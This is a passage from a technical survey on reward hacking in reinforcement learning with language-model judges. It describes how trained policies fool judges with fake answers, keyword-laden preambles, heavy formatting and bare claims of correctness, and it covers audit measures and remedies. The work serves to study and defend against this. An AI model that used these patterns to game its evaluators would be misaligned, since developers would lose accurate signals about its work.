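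There are also two reasons not to blame fine-tuning itself. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt also included the original question, so its weights were not the only change. And another fine-tuned verifier, xVerify-3B, was more accurate and accepted no more than about 1% of the fake answers in any of the six main categories. When xVerify-3B supplied the training reward, that reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

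xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly, whereas the exploited verifier reasoned first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a fake answer can steer the written reasoning toward acceptance. That is mildly encouraging for a one-token yes-or-no judge, but these verifiers saw the reference answer. Without one, as in the experiments by Wang and by Zhou, direct verdicts didn't prevent exploitation.

### Prompts that learn to please a judge

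An optimizer can exploit a judge without training any weights. In a case that Wahi describes, an AI agent checked contracts for violations and explained each finding, and a judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt, while the judge's instruction stayed fixed. Because the judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, the optimizer arrived at a prompt that made the agent open every explanation with a set passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding violations.

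The same judge had been failing some correct explanations because they lacked a standard phrase, so part of the rise may come from good explanations that now passed. The exact figures also mean little, because contract suites of this kind had at most 19 cases each. Even so, the score had stopped measuring what its designer cared about. A policy trained with reinforcement learning on this judge could presumably learn the same vocabulary, especially if an optimizer had tuned the instruction to make the judge check for standard phrases.

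How far do such gains depend on one judge? Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for four models that answered Swiss law exam questions. They used feedback from either a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, or a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. Both judges had the same instruction, so the difference in strictness came from the models. The table shows the gains on 2,541 test questions, in points out of 100:

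| Answering model | Tuned on lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned on lenient, scored by strict | Tuned on strict, scored by strict | Tuned on strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

For three of the four models, tuning on the lenient judge raised the strict judge's scores more than tuning on the strict judge itself did. Feedback from the strict judge had produced very specific advice, including a warning not to mention two articles of the criminal code in defamation cases. Elganayni and colleagues interpret this as memorization of the tuning questions.

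Every combination gained something, so the prompts did not depend entirely on one judge's preferences. But judges supplied all the scores, so the answers could have become better or only more appealing to both judges. This suggests being suspicious, when tuning a judge instruction, of rules that only make sense for a handful of labelled examples.

### Is the weakness in the wording or in the judge?

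If a policy exploits a particular sentence in the instruction, the developer can rewrite that sentence, but rewriting won't help much if the policy exploits an error the judge model would make under any wording.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that seemed to disappear when the instruction changed. The exploit appeared by accident in one of 16 GRPO runs. Qwen3-4B was learning to answer general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. After about 400 steps, the judged accuracy jumped, including on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

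The policy had started to write headings, bullet points and invented sections called "Key context". Su asked GPT-4o to put the untrained model's answers into a similar format without changing their content, and the judge accepted 17.3% of them, up from 5.3%. GPT-4o may have corrected a few facts while reformatting, but the formatting clearly influenced the judge strongly.

The judge's instruction in that run was long, with worked examples and rules for special cases. Su replaced it with a five-line prompt and did not see the exploit again in many later runs. The long instruction may not have been the cause, because Su also lowered the judge's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 0, and the exploit had been rare from the start. If it appears in one run out of 16, 20 further runs with the same setup would all be free of it more than a quarter of the time. Scoring the old answers with the new prompt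 would better test whether the instruction mattered. The long instruction was also a standard one from OpenAI that Su had not tuned on labels, so this case is only indirect evidence about tuned instructions.

Zhou held the answers fixed while changing the wording of the instruction. Judges from the Llama and Mistral families assessed the same 1,920 computer programs under a strict instruction and a lenient one. They rejected too many programs under the strict instruction and accepted far too many under the lenient one. In another test, Zhou used mathematics answers from a policy that had already learned to fool Qwen3-4B. Telling the judge to recompute the result and reject when unsure lowered its false-positive rate from 0.89 to 0.72. The rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to write down its own answer before using the policy's, although this changes the method of judging as well as the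 wording.

The instruction's wording strongly affects how many wrong answers the judge accepts. For GRPO, however, a stricter instruction helps only if it lowers the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones.

There is equally good evidence that the choice of judge model affects how often fake answers are accepted. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the acceptance rate for one kind of fake answer ranged from 0% with the untuned Qwen2.5-72B to 77.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested the newer Qwen3.8-27B on a similar set, with a reference answer in the prompt. The model accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to 1.5% of 471 problems and "True" to 0.4%, and it accepted none of the other fake answers.

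*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared two judge models on medical consultations using the same criteria. Before training, a model from the training judge's family passed the answer where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not on about a quarter of all the physicians' criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half. Because both models used the same criteria, the text alone can't explain the growing disagreement. Judges from two model families that saw no criteria preferred the untrained policy's answers, so the fall in quality was not just a result of how DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the rubric.

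### Errors that fool other judges

Another way to locate the weakness is to show a different judge the wrong answers that a policy learned to write. The fooled fraction defined earlier applies here too, with the new judge's rate of accepting ordinary wrong answers as the baseline. The values for Zhou are calculated from the published false-positive rates.

| Study | Judge used in training | Judge that re-scored | Fooled fraction |
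|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.05 and −0.18 |
| Wang | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 |
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 0.46 |
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 0.60 |
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | 0.65 |

In Wang's study, errors that fooled the weakest judge almost never fooled Llama. This may be because the weakest judge ended up accepting nearly everything, so an error didn't need to be convincing. Some of the errors that fooled the stronger Qwen judges also fooled Llama, although the figures for the 7B judge count some correct answers as errors because the checking program misread them.

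Zhou found much broader transfer. After training, judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families unanimously accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, and in 117 of these cases none had accepted the answer at the start. But the two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the Llama judge in Zhou's study was fooled only slightly, within the range that Wang found for Llama. Their measures also differ, since Wang re-scored only the errors that had fooled the training judge, while Zhou re-scored all the wrong answers.

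Some of these errors evidently seem plausible to language models in general. But neither transfer test compared different instructions, so the tests can't show whether a policy trained with one instruction would also fool a judge given a different one. A question that leads judges to assess plausibility could mislead several models in the same way.

### What a developer can learn by reading

The main argument for tuning an instruction rather than the judge's weights is that people can read and edit the result, whereas a fine-tuned verifier has no equivalent text to edit. A reviewer who reads "Accept a solution only if it writes out every step" can see how a wrong answer might satisfy it, and can delete or rewrite the sentence before training.

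Reading an instruction doesn't always reveal whether a policy can exploit it. Wahi points out that a small change in a prompt can have large effects on behaviour that are hard to predict from the text. The sentence about writing out steps looks harmless unless the reviewer considers what a policy would do with it. Most of the wrong answers in Wang's runs were ordinary-looking solutions that the judge failed to check properly, and no sentence in the instruction told the judge to accept them.

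A developer can also look for exploits by running GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier, on the policy's prompt, with the judge's score as the target, and reading the result. If flattering the judge is an easy way to raise the score, the optimized prompt will probably tell the policy to do it, as the keyword passage did in the contract case. Researchers tried this on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Most prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit in plain English, and they did so more consistently than models trained with reinforcement learning did in their written reasoning. Deleting those instructions reduced exploitation and improved true performance.

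In two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning did, so a policy may find exploits that the prompt search misses. In one task, an innocent-looking leftover in the prompt, which told the model that it was dealing with a grading script, made it copy planted wrong answers more often. A prompt with no visible exploit is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe, but a prompt that spells out an exploit gives the developer something to fix before training.

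### The experiment that would decide it

A direct test needs one judge model, one policy, one training recipe and three groups of instructions:

- **Untuned:** several plain wordings of the correctness question.
- **Tuned:** the results of several separate optimizer runs.
- **Paraphrased:** rewrites of the tuned instructions that keep their criteria but change the words.

Each group needs more than one instruction, or a quirk of a single sentence could be mistaken for an effect of tuning. The groups should also have the same average within-question AUROC on the starting policy's answers, or a difference after training might only reflect which judge was better at the start. Measuring this AUROC requires labels that neither the optimizer nor the person choosing the instructions has used. Fitting Platt constants separately for each instruction would reduce differences in the spacing of the rewards.

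Wang's setup is a good base for this experiment. The true-answer runs showed that its larger policy had room to improve, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge was strong enough that exploitation was far from complete. With four instructions per group and two runs per instruction, the experiment would take 24 runs, fewer than Wang's study used. A few more runs with true answers would show what the recipe can achieve. An experiment of this size could still miss a modest effect. With four runs per judge, Wang's 95% interval for the difference in fooled fraction between two judges ran from 0.04 to 0.32.

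The main outcomes are accuracy by gold labels and the false-positive rate, with each threshold set to accept the same share of correct answers at the start. If the tuned group ends with more accepted errors and lower accuracy, tuning has created a proxy for quality that the policy can exploit and that AUROC doesn't detect. A developer should then prefer a plain question to a tuned one with the same AUROC. If the groups end up alike, tuning adds no extra risk, and any real gain in AUROC is probably worth having. If the tuned group does better, the tuned instruction's criteria have closed loopholes in the plain question.

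It would also be useful to train against the best tuned instruction and the original without matching their AUROC, since developers choose between those two. A tuned instruction could be somewhat easier to exploit than a plain one of equal AUROC and still be the better reward, because it starts out more accurate than the original.

The second half of the experiment is to score every trained policy's answers under all the instructions, and with a different judge model. For a policy trained on a tuned instruction, the pattern of acceptance shows where the weakness lies:

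| Who accepts the new errors | Likely weakness | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction used in training | Its exact wording | Vary the wording |
| Its paraphrases too, but not the plain questions | A criterion that tuning added | Remove or repair the criterion |
| Every instruction, but only with this judge model | The judge model | Use another judge |
| Other judge models as well | Errors that look right to language models generally | Use a check that doesn't rely on how an answer looks |

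Some developers already act as if the first row were true. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, can pick a judge prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't fit one fixed wording, but it includes no test of whether this works. With GRPO, it would be safer to use the same randomly chosen prompt for every answer in a group. Otherwise an answer could beat the others just because its prompt was more lenient.

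The re-scoring needs no new training, so a developer can do it with answers saved from an earlier run. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar re-scoring, done after a policy increasingly claimed to satisfy its rubric, even when its answers lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. A keyword search found the answers with such claims. Qwen3-32B then graded them again under a revised instruction, which gave no credit for the claims alone and required the judge to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met.

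## Auditing the judge before and during training

An audit can start with the labelled sample from the calibration check, which contains several of the policy's own answers to each question. A few hundred questions are enough. The sample gives the within-question AUROC, the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, and the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted.

Wang used eight answers to each of 256 problems for this and fitted the Platt constants on a separate set. The threshold must then stay fixed for the whole run, or the false-positive rates at different times won't be comparable.

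These figures depend on both the judge and the policy. Every judge that Wang paired with both policies initially accepted a larger share of the 1.5B policy's wrong answers than of the 0.5B policy's.

### How many errors already pass

Zhou combines two of these measurements into a risk score:

$$\text{risk} = \text{FPR}_0 \times (1 - a_0)$$

FPR₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training and *a*₀ is the policy's accuracy, so the score is the chance that a random answer is wrong but the judge accepts it. For Wang's 0.5B policy and the Qwen2.5-3B judge, FPR₀ was 0.265 and about 24% of early samples were right, so the score is 0.265 × 0.76, or about 0.20.

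Zhou reports that the risk score correctly ranked settings with different answer formats and model families by how far the judge's pass rate later exceeded accuracy. Some of this agreement is expected, because the score is nearly the same as the gap before training. It predicts growth in the gap much less well, as figures from Zhou's comparison of four Qwen3 models show. Each model judged its own answers, and the risk scores and growth are calculated from the published rates.

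| Model | Starting accuracy | Starting false-positive rate | Risk score | Gap after training | Approximate growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 4B | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 8B | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 14B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The gap grew most for the 8B model, which had the lowest risk score. A strict judge's false-positive rate has more room to rise, so a low score suggests low risk during the first updates but is only weak evidence about later ones.

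### Exposure

The risk score treats all wrong answers alike. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* looks at 14 specific patterns instead, such as answers with no mathematical content and bare claims to be correct, and tries to predict which one a policy will exploit first. Its predictor is exposure:

$$E = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of responses per training step, *p̂* is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore how many times per step the pattern earns a reward when training begins.

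The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for 300 steps of 256 responses on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges supplied the reward. The researchers measured *p̂* on 4,000 sampled answers and FPR by submitting each pattern to the judge on 471 problems. They used the exact strings that the policy would produce, because the acceptance rate for one string could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

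Without intervention, only 19 of this policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the patterns. So the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy. This varied each pattern's frequency while the judge's tendency to accept it stayed the same, which allows a causal test of frequency. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

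A pattern counted as exploited once the share of evaluation answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs.

| Measure before training | Ranked the first exploited pattern top | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| Acceptance by the judge alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the policy alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
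| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

AUROC in this table is the chance that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one, across 24 runs with four of the judges. The last row treats a less accurate judge as riskier, so its value below 0.5 means that exploitation was, if anything, more common with the more accurate judges. The comparison puts accuracy at a slight disadvantage because accuracy is one number per judge and can't distinguish patterns within a run. Acceptance alone also predicts exploitation well, so exposure mainly helps when a judge readily accepts something the policy seldom writes.

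Exposure also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was easier to exploit than the less accurate model it came from. In the new runs, the fine-tuned verifier accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one.

### A calculation with two patterns

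In six more runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In one of these runs, both patterns were unsupported claims that the answer was correct. The policy produced pattern A in 2.13% of answers and pattern B in 0.59%. The judge accepted pattern A 61% of the time and pattern B 90% of the time.

$$E_A = 256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3, \qquad E_B = 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

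The judge was more lenient with B, but A would collect more than twice as many rewards at first. A formula fitted to the main runs predicts when exploitation begins:

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log E$$

This gives a predicted onset of step 82 for A, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. The policy exploited A first, at step 60. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first, and the onset fell inside its window but earlier than the central prediction. In the two runs with the opposite design, the policy first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted three times as often, even though the other pattern was more frequent.

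Exposure describes only the starting policy, so it doesn't predict what happens later in training. In three of the six runs, the other pattern had taken over by step 300, and each time the judge accepted that pattern more often. In repeats of four main runs, a fixed rule rejected one pattern, and exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four. Two of these repeats blocked the original winner, which delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other before the policy moved to another pattern.

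### Why hard questions matter

Every case of exploitation occurred on problems that the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on problems it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, so the difference probably comes from how much each reward was worth. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

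$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The 7 appears because the trainer uses the sample standard deviation. If only one answer passes, its advantage is 2.47, but if five pass, each gets 0.72. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard questions and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard questions, though the two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, which may have contributed to the difference. An audit that samples only questions the policy usually solves could miss this danger entirely.

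A pattern also has to do better than the answers around it. The researchers therefore tested a second score, with *q*₀ as the judge's acceptance rate for all the starting policy's answers:

$$\hat{p}\,\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Its AUROC was 0.993, mainly because it gave lower scores to patterns on easy questions. One prediction failed in a run with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never spread.

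### Applying exposure to a yes-probability

All seven judges saw the correct answer and gave verdicts rather than probabilities, so applying these results to a yes-probability produced without a reference answer is an inference. With a graded reward, a pattern can spread even if it never passes the threshold. For example, if a pattern always scores 0.40 and the other answers to a hard question average 0.15, its exposure at a threshold of 0.50 is zero, but GRPO would still reinforce it.

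A better measure for a graded reward would use the advantages directly. The developer can sample groups from the starting policy, compute advantages exactly as training would, and multiply each pattern's frequency by its average advantage. This measure would need its own test, and the lowest exposure at which a pattern took off in the main runs, 1.92, wouldn't apply to it.

Reference-free judges also accept many ordinary mistakes from the start. In Wang's pairing above, a risk score of 0.20 means the judge accepts about 13 errors among the 64 answers in each update, so the policy can be rewarded for errors without producing anything rare. But these errors have less in common than 13 copies of one string would, so rewarding them may not push the policy in a single direction.

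### Predictors for yes-or-no judges

Wang tested 11 measurements taken before training, using actual yes-or-no rewards. The table shows how well some of them ranked eight policy-judge pairings by how badly the judge was eventually fooled.

| Measurement | Rank correlation with the later fooled fraction |
|---|---|
| Calibration slope | 0.95 |
| Share of within-group score variance unrelated to correctness | 0.95 |
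| Zhou's risk score | 0.88 |
| AUROC | 0.76 |
| False-positive rate | 0.71 |
| Detection of a wrong last step | 0.57 |

The calibration slope comes from fitting correctness to the logit gap, like the constant *a* in Platt scaling. For the 0.5B policy, it ranged from 0.11 with Qwen2.5-7B, the hardest judge to fool, to 1.08 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Wang notes that the slope mostly measures the scale of a judge's logits. That scale happened to follow quality among these judges, but there is no strong reason to expect this in other model families.

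Wang then kept the prediction formulas unchanged and tested them on three new judges. AUROC put all three in the right order, with an average error of 0.095 in the predicted fooled fraction. The slope put Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B in the wrong order and had an average error of 0.188. A random guess orders three judges correctly one time in six, so this result is weak evidence for AUROC, but it is still a good reason to distrust the slope. Picking the best of 11 measurements on eight pairings can select a lucky winner, just as picking the best of many instructions can.

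### What these predictions leave out

All the exposure runs used one training recipe. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows how much the recipe can matter. It reports 325 runs in which policies learned to program in environments with known loopholes, and defines onset as the step when at least half the answers exploit a loophole. Policies that exploited loopholes more often before training sometimes reached onset later than policies that did so less often. Changing the learning rate, the order of the questions or the number of answers per question also changed when the same starting policy reached onset.

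Researchers fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when exploitation would begin under eight training recipes for a four-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were typically off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. Exploitation began earlier when more answers were sampled per question, and it got worse when training moved from easy to hard questions. This kind of forecast needs a program that can detect the exploit, and developers don't have one for ordinary wrong solutions that look right.

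Some exploitable habits also appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a bonus to answers that showed a known bias, such as self-praise or a particular format. The policy began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings. It did not do so in the other two, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature. Exploitation generally began earlier when the feature had tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps. Training on good answers can spread such a habit before the policy starts to misuse it, so a developer should count how often the habit appears in right answers as well as wrong ones.

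An audit can find undeserved rewards without showing how much harm they will do. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained model and recorded which ones passed weak tests but failed stricter ones. This predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But after 400 steps, the policy trained on the weak tests was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the strict tests, and the rate of false positives hadn't grown during training. The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters. A language-model judge might also give a policy more room to exploit it than a test suite does, because a test suite accepts a fixed set of programs.

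### What to log during training

Moya and colleagues proved that the ordinary training record can't show which accepted answers are wrong, so the developer needs a measurement from outside the training loop. Zhou uses gold labels on questions kept out of training, which the judge never sees, and calls them a hidden anchor.

With the hidden check, trainers can track the judge's discrimination, which is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For Zhou's four-billion-parameter model, discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06 during training. By then the judge could barely separate right answers from wrong ones, even though its pass rate looked excellent.

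A useful log contains:

- the acceptance rate at the threshold chosen before training;
- gold accuracy on the hidden set, with both sampled and greedy answers;
- the false-positive rate on the wrong answers in that set;
- the spread of raw scores within each group, before standardizing;
- scores for the same answers under another instruction and from a judge not used in training.

Automatic checks should be frequent. In Wang's pairings, the fooled fraction typically passed 0.3 after 13 to 49 updates, so a check every 50 updates would usually have come too late.

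A second judge is most useful where no gold answers exist. In *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o mini supplied the reward for an eight-billion-parameter policy that answered medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, graded a separate set every 20 steps. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The second judge's score then fell from its peak of 31%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

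The direction of the curves matters more than the distance between them. A judge that is always stricter by the same amount produces a constant gap but can't make one curve fall while the other rises. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence, because several model families missed some of the same errors in Zhou's study.

The spread of the judge's scores shows how much signal they provide. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward varies little across the starting policy's answers, both the reward and true quality improve slowly, even if the reward is accurate. That analysis doesn't include GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can enlarge noise.

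A useful audit therefore measures how much of the spread in scores is related to correctness. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the first and third are right. The right answers average 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.7. That difference accounts for 20% of the variance, so the other 80% comes from something else.

### How many labels this takes

For a false-positive rate *f* measured on *n* independent wrong answers, the 95% margin of error is about

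$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

A rate near 0.5 measured on 200 wrong answers has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07. Collecting 200 wrong answers takes about 500 labelled answers from a policy that is right 60% of the time, and 2,000 from one that is right 90% of the time.

Comparing two checkpoints is less precise than measuring one. With 200 wrong answers at each, the margin for the change is about 0.10, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 could easily be noise. The rise from 0.27 to 0.86 in Wang's run is well outside that margin. Each answer should also come from a different question. If the 200 wrong answers are four each from 50 questions, and the judge's decisions on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the margin for a single measurement grows from 0.07 to 0.095.

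Rare patterns need far larger samples, but a program can often count them without gold labels. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 answers, its true frequency could still be as high as 0.075%. When people have to label the answers, they can start with only the accepted ones. If near 20% of accepted answers are wrong, labelling 100 of them is enough to estimate that share to within about 8 percentage points, though that share isn't the false-positive rate.

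The gold labels need checking too. Wang reviewed 300 accepted answers that the checking program had marked wrong and found that 17 were right. In each case the program had read a later number as the answer, such as the "2" in "240 oysters in 2 hours". For one pairing, correcting such mistakes lowered the fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37. Zhang reviewed 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strict ones, and could confirm only about 48% as wrong.

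### Reading the signs

The causes below are starting points for reading a sample of answers, since different problems can produce the same curves.

| Sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Acceptance and greedy gold accuracy rise, and the false-positive rate is steady | Better answers |
| Accuracy of training samples rises, but greedy gold accuracy is flat | Sharpening |
| Acceptance and the false-positive rate rise, but gold accuracy is flat or falls | Judge exploitation |
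| The training judge's score rises while a second judge's score falls | A weakness specific to the training judge or its instruction |
| Both judges' scores rise, but gold accuracy is flat | Errors that look right to language models generally |
| Gold accuracy drops suddenly while acceptance is steady | A new answer format that the checking program misreads, or broken answers that the judge still accepts |
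| Raw scores within groups become nearly equal | Near-identical answers, or a judge that now accepts almost everything |
| False positives cluster on a few questions | Wrong stored answers, ambiguous questions, or mistakes this judge can't detect |

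## Keeping the reward tied to correctness

When an audit shows that the judge is accepting more wrong answers, a developer can change how the judge reaches its verdict, give it some true answers, or limit what the policy gains from a high score. Only a few of these remedies have been tested in training with a yes-probability as the reward.

| Remedy | Reward in the tests | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
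| Judge solves the problem first | Verdicts | A capable judge and answers that a program can compare |
| True answers on some questions | Yes-probabilities | A small set of labels |
| Several judges | Yes-probabilities and verdicts | One or more extra scores per answer |
| Judge that reasons | Ratings from 0 to 9 | Up to about 1,000 tokens per judgment |
| Debate with a critic | Share of eight votes | Training the policy in two roles |
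| Penalty for drift | Ratings | Nothing extra |
| Early stopping | Yes-probabilities | Gold labels |
| Cap on high scores | No direct test | Nothing extra |
| Gating by a hard check | Ratings and trained step scores | A program that can reject some answers |

### Solving the problem first

Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers when told to recompute the result, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. The judge's own answers were right 97% of the time. Zhou got a similar result with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted 3.5% of wrong answers when it wrote down its own first.

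A judge that only has to recompute can follow the policy's steps and agree with them. A judge that has already worked out an answer has something to compare. In Carol's problem it would get 20%, see that the policy got 12%, and reject. It would accept 12% only if it had also divided minutes by hours. This puts a ceiling on the false-positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = P(\text{judge's answer} = \text{policy's answer} \mid \text{policy wrong}) \le 1 - a_J$$

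Here *a*<sub>*J*</sub> is the judge's own accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong. The judge can match a wrong answer only if it is wrong too, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a ceiling of 0.07. The measured rate was even lower because the judge's wrong answers often differed from the policy's. With the recompute instruction, the rate was still ten times the ceiling, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently.

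The bound requires that the judge's answer not depend on the policy's. The surest way to achieve this is to hide the policy's answer until the judge has finished its own. Zhou used this blind version as a training reward with three seeds, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, but there was little room to improve, since accuracy had risen only about 3 points even with true answers.

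Blind solving takes less compute than it might seem, because one solution serves every answer in a GRPO group and the developer can store it for later use. The judge's solution acts as an answer key, so if it is wrong, training rewards the policy for repeating the judge's mistake.

The judge therefore has to be good at the task. In Zhou's experiment, it solved 93% of problems, while the policy, which was the same model with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. Few developers will have a gap that large. Zhou also had judges choose among 16 programs per task, without any training. An eight-billion-parameter judge overestimated the pass rate of the programs it chose by 38 percentage points, which fell to 23 points when it committed to its own solution first. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first raised the overestimate from 59 to 64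 points.

The bound also applies only when answers either match or don't. Two good essays on the same subject won't be identical, so a judge that has written its own essay still has to decide whether the policy's is good, and nothing limits how often it gets that wrong. The judge in Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, has instructions to answer each of the "hard prompts" itself before comparing two replies. A policy trained in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still scored 86.2% there with GPT-4.1 as the judge, largely by inventing requirements that its own reply met.

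Zhou used verdicts rather than yes-probabilities. A developer who wants a graded reward could sample several blind solutions and use the share that match the policy's answer as the reward.

### Showing the judge some true answers

The late collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's method, RLME, came from a judge that never saw a true answer. When they repeated the long run with the true answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the questions, accuracy stayed stable. With true answers for only 1% of the questions, which would be 100 labels in a training set of 10,000, accuracy declined slightly.

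The true answer appeared only in the judge's prompt, so the policy couldn't tell which questions were labelled with one. A boast that earned a high score on most questions would earn a very low one if the policy's answer was wrong and the judge's prompt included the true answer. This works best if the developer picks the labelled questions at random. If they are all easy, the policy may learn to be accurate on easy questions and persuasive on hard ones.

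Surprisingly, labelling 1% of the questions is enough, and the form of the reward may explain why. Rentschler and Roberts used log *p* as the reward and did not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose two answers to an unlabelled question have yes-probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Their rewards differ by 0.009, so their advantages are about ±0.0045. On a labelled question, a right answer might get 0.99 and a wrong one 0.001, which gives advantages of about ±3.4. The labelled question has about 760 times as much influence on the update. If the trainer divided by the standard deviation, both pairs would have advantages of ±1, and the labelled 1% of the questions would have about 1% of the influence.

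If this explanation is right, ordinary GRPO will need more labels or extra weight on the labelled questions. The result also comes from one four-billion-parameter policy that judged its own answers to school mathematics problems. Shen and colleagues' CodeGen runs, which used a frozen judge, provide some support because adding true-answer rewards on labelled questions prevented a collapse there too.

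Giving the judge the true answer doesn't help if the judge is too weak to use it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge was given the true answer to every GSM8K problem and rated solutions from 1 to 5. The policy still learned to raise its score by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. For labelled questions, it is safer to have a program compare the policy's answer with the true one when possible.

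### Why voting fails

Rentschler and Roberts also tried averaging log *p* over four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found patterns that most of the judges scored highly.

Requiring all judges to agree is stricter, but Zhou's panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges still accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. In both cases, the panel had accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training.

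Voting works when judges make different mistakes. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept only 0.5³, or 12.5%. But they tend to accept the same answers, so the true figure is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.37$$

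Training makes this worse by changing the mix of wrong answers. If all of them become plausible, the panel accepts 73% of them (0.9³). A majority vote would accept more.

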